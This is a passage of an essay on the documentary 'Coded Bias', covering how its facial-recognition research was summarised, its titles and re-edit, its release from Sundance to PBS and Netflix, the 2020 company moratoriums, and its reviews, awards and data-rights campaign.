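Tufekci's next claim is weaker. She says that about 100,000 votes decided the 2016 presidential election, and that one message could turn out three times as many. About 78,000 votes in Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin decided it, and roughly one in eleven Americans lives in those states. If 340,000 extra votes were spread evenly across the country, about 31,000 would be cast there, for all candidates together. If Facebook had shown the message only to one side's supporters, that side might have gained about 15,000. On these figures, a single message would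 not have changed the result in 2016, but it could have in 2000, when George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes. Tufekci is right that a platform could tip a very close election, and that outsiders would struggle to notice, because each user sees only their own screen.

Kantayya drew a bigger conclusion from the experiment, telling Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI in September 2020 that it "disrupts our notion of free will". The experiment is weak support for that claim, because nearly everyone who got its reminder to vote did what they would have done anyway.

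### "Identify", "detect" and "classify"

The publicity had to condense the research even further. Sundance's 2020 synopsis says Buolamwini finds that most facial-recognition software "does not accurately identify" women or people with darker skin. Her audits covered only five companies and tested how accurately their software classified gender, rather than whether it could identify people.

The official synopsis in the Sloan Film Summit's case study is more careful, saying that "many" technologies do not accurately "detect" darker-skinned faces or "classify" women's. The description on Michigan State University's library site says only "some algorithms". The discussion guide has the best wording, that the software fails "more often" on these faces than on others, which is a comparison, as the audits were. The guide also warns that people use "facial recognition" as a catch-all term. It was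 still in progress in September 2020, judging by the date on one of its references. MIT Black History's *"Coded Bias" official trailer* (2020) still has the Sundance wording, next to news from June 2020.

The later versions partly address the complaint from Amazon and ITIF that people were confusing different tasks, whether or not they were made for that reason. The film itself never fully separates the tasks. Buolamwini says she tried other systems to see whether they would detect her face, then says they did better on men and on lighter skin, but that result comes from the gender audit. She later says that Amazon's distinction between analysis and recognition "doesn't even make sense". She had reason to object to Amazon calling the two "completely different", but viewers learn only from a later passing remark that software was guessing people's gender.

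### Titles and cuts

Kantayya wanted to call the film *Racist Robots*. "I loved that title so much!" she told Filmmaker Magazine, "but people wouldn't let me keep it." It probably never got beyond conversation, since the film appears in grant records as *Code for Bias* from September 2018. *Code for Bias* still appears in the text of the Sundance Institute's project record and of a 2020 page from the festival DokuFest, though both are headed *Coded Bias*. *Racist Robots* would have been catchier, but it would have suggested the Hollywood version of AI, which Broussard spends her first scene debunking.

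By Kantayya's account, the film "wasn't really finished" when it premiered at Sundance in January 2020, after the team had done a great deal of work in a short time to meet the deadline. Watching with the audience, she could feel where people were following the film and where she might have lost them, and she re-edited it accordingly. She finished the new version in June for the Human Rights Watch Film Festival in New York and calls it the director's cut. That term usually means a version without a studio's changes, but Kantayya had decided when to stop editing both versions, so she seems to mean only that she was now satisfied.

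Kantayya says she felt a difference in how people received the June cut. Her impression is hard to judge because the Algorithmic Justice League lists the New York festival's screening as virtual, so she could not have watched a cinema audience react as she had at Sundance. She has explained why she re-edited the film without listing what she changed.

### "I couldn't find any qualified men"

Kantayya told Independent Lens that people at every public Sundance screening asked why the scientists and mathematicians were mostly women. The discussion guide profiles ten of the film's main contributors, and all but Ravi Naik, a British human rights lawyer, are women. At the premiere, Kantayya answered, "I couldn't find any qualified men," reversing a familiar excuse for leaving women out. Kendall reported the line in *'Coded Bias' Exposes the Tech Made without Women and People of Color*.

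In a longer answer to Mjølkeråen, she said the film reverses the gender ratio of most films about technology. She said audiences accept a film about AI in which every expert is a white man and do not ask the director to explain it. She added that women make up 14% of AI researchers and that she had no figure for people of colour.

Kantayya is less consistent about how deliberately she chose women as experts. In June 2020 she told Mjølkeråen that she is "certainly conscious" of whom she presents as an expert, but in November she told Martin that she only started to notice the pattern after people commented on it, for instance at Sundance. The festival's synopsis had already described women as "leading the charge", so someone had noticed earlier. She also told Martin that women are leading the AI industry, which is hard to square with the 14% figure. Her narrower claim, that women were leading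 the work on bias, is much easier to defend, because women had run the audits and written the books she started from.

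## From Sundance to PBS and Netflix

Independent documentaries usually premiere at a festival, which attracts critics and possible buyers, and then have a short cinema run, which gets them reviewed in newspapers and makes them eligible for more awards. Television and streaming then supply most of the viewers. *Coded Bias* went through these stages in a little over 14 months, although the pandemic closed cinemas soon after its festival premiere.

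### Five screenings in Utah

The film premiered at 6 p.m. on Sunday 26 January 2020 at the Park Avenue Theatre in Park City, Utah. It was one of 16 films in Sundance's US Documentary Competition. The Algorithmic Justice League's *Coded Bias screenings* (2020) lists four more showings over the next six days, in Park City and Salt Lake City, including one that started at 11:59 p.m.

That Sunday, four hours before the premiere, Buolamwini discussed art and the "coded gaze", her term for the bias of the people who build a technology, on Sundance's official public panel with the media artist Lynn Hershman Leeson and other guests. Kendall also quotes her at the festival saying that a system's uses matter as much as whether it works, and that people should always ask "Should this exist?" She compared checking for bias to washing, saying that anyone who took "the bias shower" once in 2020 would stink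 by 2021.

*Boys State* won the competition's Grand Jury Prize. PBS lists *Coded Bias* as a nominee, but every film in the competition was one. Film-makers also go to Sundance to find a distributor, and Kantayya does not seem to have found one for American cinemas. The Numbers, a box-office database, lists the film as released by her own company, 7th Empire Media.

### Festivals at home

*Coded Bias* was due to play next at SXSW in Austin, Texas, but the city cancelled the festival on 6 March, a week before it was to open. The Film Stage still reviewed the film as an SXSW title. San Francisco's festival also cancelled its April edition. Both festivals are still listed among the film's festivals, so "official selection" in 2020 did not always mean that an audience saw the film. CPH:DOX in Copenhagen and Hot Docs in Toronto went online.

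Most Americans got their first chance to see the film through the Human Rights Watch Film Festival in New York, which was also online. The Algorithmic Justice League called this the "US virtual premiere". The film streamed for two days from 3 a.m. on Thursday 11 June, with a live panel on the Friday evening. The festival showed the revised cut, which PEN America's *Human Rights Watch Film Festival* (2020) lists at 85 minutes, although most later listings give 90.

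Other festivals showed the film through the summer and autumn. What Not to Doc's *On TV* lists Melbourne, Warsaw, Denver and BlackStar, a Philadelphia festival for film-makers of colour. At the Hamptons festival in October, ticket holders could watch it at home for a week.

### The second week of June

The New York festival fell in the week that three large companies limited their sales of facial recognition. On Monday 8 June, IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, told Congress that the company no longer offered general-purpose facial recognition or analysis software (Meyer, 2020, *IBM pulls out of facial recognition, fearing racial profiling and mass surveillance*). On Wednesday, Amazon announced a one-year moratorium on police use of Rekognition. On Thursday, Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to American police departments until there was a federal law.

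IBM and Amazon had therefore acted before the New York stream opened, and Microsoft acted the day it opened. Until then the film had played a few times in Utah and at a few online festivals abroad, so it is very unlikely to have influenced any of the three decisions.

Kantayya does not say that it did. In her letter in Coded Bias' *Activist Toolkit* (2020), which she wrote while she could hear protesters outside her Brooklyn window, she credits the research of the women in the film and the citizens who "take the streets to push politicians to act". In a statement that VIMooZ published before the November release, she said, "Look what happened when informed science meets citizen activism."

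The protests over the police killing of George Floyd almost certainly prompted the three companies to change course. Krishna's letter named Floyd, Ahmaud Arbery and Breonna Taylor, according to ASIS International's *IBM Discontinues Facial Recognition Business to Advance Racial Equality*, and it backed proposals in the policing bill then before Congress. The timing also suggests that the protests were the cause. Buolamwini and Gebru had published their audit more than two years earlier, and Amazon had spent part of 2019 disputing the second one, but neither audit had stopped the sales. All three companies acted within three weeks of Floyd's death.

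The research helps explain why the companies gave up facial recognition in particular, since the protests alone could have led to some other concession. VentureBeat's *IBM walked away from facial recognition. What about Amazon and Microsoft?* credits the audits with making lawmakers far more aware of racial and gender bias in the technology. In Radical AI's *IBM, Microsoft, and Amazon Disavow Facial Recognition Technology*, Deborah Raji, who worked on the second audit, described the decisions as the result of "years of advocacy" meeting a chaotic moment. Raji's account is close to Kantayya's, and Raji had a better view of the companies.

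Amazon's reasons are less clear. In its short announcement, the company mentioned neither the protests nor the audits, and said that a year might give Congress time to write rules. New America's *Companies Are Halting Law Enforcement Use of Facial Recognition Technology* (2020) nevertheless described all three companies as citing the technology's effect on people of colour.

Kantayya leaves out how little the companies gave up. *Black Lives Matter could change facial recognition forever* (2020), a column reprinted in The Nation Thailand, credits the protesters with a win but points out that none of the three was a major supplier of facial recognition to the police. Specialists such as NEC and Clearview AI kept selling it, and IBM kept supporting its existing customers.

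She also overstates the result when she says in the same statement that the companies "put their racially biased surveillance technology down". Amazon had only paused police use of its technology, a pause it extended indefinitely in May 2021. Microsoft announced in 2022 that it would retire the feature that guessed people's gender, which is what the audits had tested, and in 2024 its terms still barred American police departments from its face service. IBM's promise covered only "general-purpose" facial recognition, and in 2023 the company took a British government contract, worth about £55 million, for a biometrics system that includes face matching for police and immigration officers.

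### Virtual cinema

*Coded Bias* opened at Metrograph, a New York art-house cinema, on 11 November 2020. Women Make Movies' *CODED BIAS Opens in Theaters Nationwide* describes this as a theatrical premiere, but the same page lists Metrograph under the film's virtual cinema, and New York's cinemas did not reopen until the following March. (VIMooZ has the film opening that day at the Museum of the Moving Image in Queens. The distributor's list puts the museum a week later, with the wider release.)

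The wider release began on 18 November in virtual cinemas, where viewers rent a film through a local venue's web page and watch it at home, and the venue keeps part of the money. Northwest Film Forum in Seattle charged $12 and sold only to viewers in the United States. Berkeley's art museum and film archive told customers that renting through its link would benefit the museum, according to BAMPFA's *Streaming* (2020). It offered the film for about two months, much longer than a small documentary normally stays in a cinema. Women Make Movies lists 58 venues, from Juneau in Alaska to Miami. The Sloan Film Summit case study gives a total of more than 80, which is possible if others joined later.

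Kantayya's company released Coded Bias, and Women Make Movies publicised its run and handled sales to schools and libraries. The film reached many of its cinemas through Science on Screen, a programme that pays independent cinemas to pair films with talks by scientists. The Coolidge Corner Theatre near Boston started the programme in 2005, and the Sloan Foundation, which also funded Coded Bias, has helped spread it across the country since 2011.

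With cinemas shut, the talks also moved online. On 19 November the Coolidge Corner Theatre streamed a free discussion with Kantayya, Buolamwini, Safiya Noble and Clare Garvie, the Georgetown researcher who had testified beside Buolamwini in 2019. Real Art Ways, a venue in Hartford, Connecticut, advertised the CNN commentator Van Jones as moderator. The Coolidge later reported more than 64,000 views for the 26 online events of its 2019–20 season, but gave no separate figure for this film.

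The only box-office figure on record is $10,236, which The Numbers attributes entirely to one theatre on the weekend of 13 November. The theatre was almost certainly Metrograph, and the screening was almost certainly online. At the price charged in Seattle, that would be about 850 rentals, a respectable weekend for one small cinema.

The $10,236 figure is nearly useless as a measure of the film's earnings. The database lists the same total for the weekend, the United States and the world, so the figure covers only one weekend at one venue. It leaves out all other venues, later weeks, school sales, PBS and Netflix. It may also leave out Metrograph's first two days, because the film opened on a Wednesday.

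### PBS, then Netflix

*Independent Lens*, the PBS documentary series that ITVS presents, broadcast the film on Monday 22 March 2021 at 10 p.m. Eastern time. ITVS's *Critically Acclaimed Coded Bias to Premiere on PBS* (2021) had announced the date in January and said viewers could also stream it on the PBS app. The broadcast let people across the country watch without buying a ticket or a subscription, which mattered because Kantayya wanted to reach the people automated systems score as well as those who already read about those systems.

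Netflix released the film worldwide on 5 April, two weeks later. Center for Humane Technology's *Coded Bias with Shalini Kantayya* (2021) confirms the date. Netflix had also released Kantayya's *Catching the Sun* globally in 2016. Netflix, which did not make *Coded Bias*, acquired the streaming rights to it, according to the Sloan case study. The case study does not give the price, the length of the licence or the date of the deal.

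The size of the Netflix audience is also unknown. Netflix only began publishing weekly viewing hours in November 2021. The best clue is a review on a privacy blog, The New Oil, whose writer recalled that the film ranked high in Netflix's American top ten, "I think #4?" He also enjoyed the irony of Netflix heavily promoting a film about the dangers of algorithms. A top-ten position is plausible for a new release, but his uncertain recollection is weak evidence, and a ranking would not show how many people watched to the end.

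### Reviews and prizes

Critics liked the film. In May 2026 it had a score of 100% on Rotten Tomatoes, which means the site counted all 49 reviews as favourable, however mild. The *New York Times* called it the "most cleareyed" of several recent documentaries about big technology companies, and praised it for approaching a sprawling subject through the people it hurts. David Rooney of the *Hollywood Reporter* called it "a chilling plunge into Orwellian reality", a line that the Los Angeles cinema chain Laemmle used to promote the film.

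The audience score on the same Rotten Tomatoes page is lower, at 60%, but it is based on only a little over 50 ratings, too few to reveal much about viewers in general. Critics complained mainly about style, and The Spool objected to some of the graphics. But the Cinema Eye Honors, which recognise craft in documentaries, nominated the film for its animation.

*Coded Bias* won most of its prizes at smaller festivals. Women Make Movies lists the award for best international documentary at Calgary, an award from the World Organisation Against Torture at a human rights festival, and three honours at the Social Impact Media Awards, including best director. The film also won a prize at the Hamptons for excellence in documentary filmmaking, sponsored by New York Women in Film & Television, and was nominated for best science documentary at the Critics' Choice awards. *Variety* had predicted it would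 be an Oscar contender, but it did not make the Academy's shortlist of 15.

*Coded Bias* was nominated for an NAACP Image Award in 2021. VIMooZ lists the other nominees as *All In: The Fight for Democracy*, *John Lewis: Good Trouble*, *Mr. Soul!* and *On the Record*, and Women Make Movies' *WMM Films and Alums Nominated for NAACP Image Awards* agrees on the four it names. *John Lewis: Good Trouble* won. The Sloan case study misnames the event as the "52nd NCAA Image Awards" and says that the film competed against *Attica*, *Summer of Soul* and three other films. The NAACP (2022) lists those five films as nominees for its 53rd awards, a year later, and does not include *Coded Bias*.

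*The 43rd News & Documentary Emmys Nominees* (2022) lists *Coded Bias* in the science and technology category and credits it to *Independent Lens* and PBS, not Netflix. CNN's *The Hunt for Planet B* won. *Picture a Scientist*, a film about sexism in science that Sloan had also funded and the Coolidge had also promoted online, also lost.

### What viewers were asked to do

Kantayya wanted the film to lead to action, and she had help. Chicken & Egg Pictures, which supports women and nonbinary documentary makers, included it in its Project: Hatched programme in 2020, and Firelight Media gave a grant for the campaign. In *Beyond Resilience*, Kantayya describes inviting more than a hundred grassroots organisations to a special screening, then asking which of their campaigns the film could promote. In return, she hoped they would share the film with their members. She says everyone asks "What can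 I do?" at the end, and the toolkit was meant to answer that question.

It gives practical advice on how to host a screening, how to request public records on police surveillance, and how technology workers can press their employers. It is less reliable as a reference work. Its glossary repeats the film's mistake about China to activists and teachers, defining a social credit score as a single AI system designed by the Chinese Communist Party.

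The campaign centred on a "Universal Declaration of Data Rights as Human Rights". Kantayya got the idea from the Human Rights Watch festival, and she asked British data-rights lawyers to help draft it because the European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, had no American equivalent. The declaration calls for a right to see, correct and erase personal data, consent before anyone collects biometric data, and a moratorium on police facial recognition.

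Buolamwini also worked on the text. The toolkit prints one version under what looks like a stray editing note, "Buolamwini revision", with a comment that she "took out citizen". In that version people must decide "if and how" the police use such tools. The version on the film's website, still there in August 2026, includes the word "citizens" and asks people to decide only "how". The missing "if" matters because Buolamwini had asked at Sundance whether the police should use such tools.

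By about May 2021, when a social media campaign for the declaration began, Kantayya counted more than 800 signatures. That is a small number for a petition attached to a Netflix film, but Amnesty International, Color of Change and other organisations backed it, which probably mattered more than a long list of names. She also planned to show the film to Democrats in Congress and deliver the declaration to Capitol Hill. The Sloan case study, from April 2022, does not report that she did either.

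The film's use in education may have been more lasting. Schools and universities often asked for the film, according to the campaign's own impact report, and the film-makers began designing a free curriculum with students at North Central University in Minnesota. As of 2026, Women Make Movies still sells the DVD and a digital licence, and offers streaming to institutions. In April 2025, the listings site Watchmode listed Netflix as the only American streaming source for home viewers.

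The public funding behind the film's television premiere has since ended. In 2021 ITVS said the Corporation for Public Broadcasting funded *Independent Lens*, with smaller contributions from PBS, foundations and a federal arts agency. In July 2025 Congress cancelled $1.1 billion it had already approved for the corporation, which then began to close down. ITVS has continued to operate, and by March 2026 its website was advertising a new documentary hub on YouTube, run jointly with PBS.
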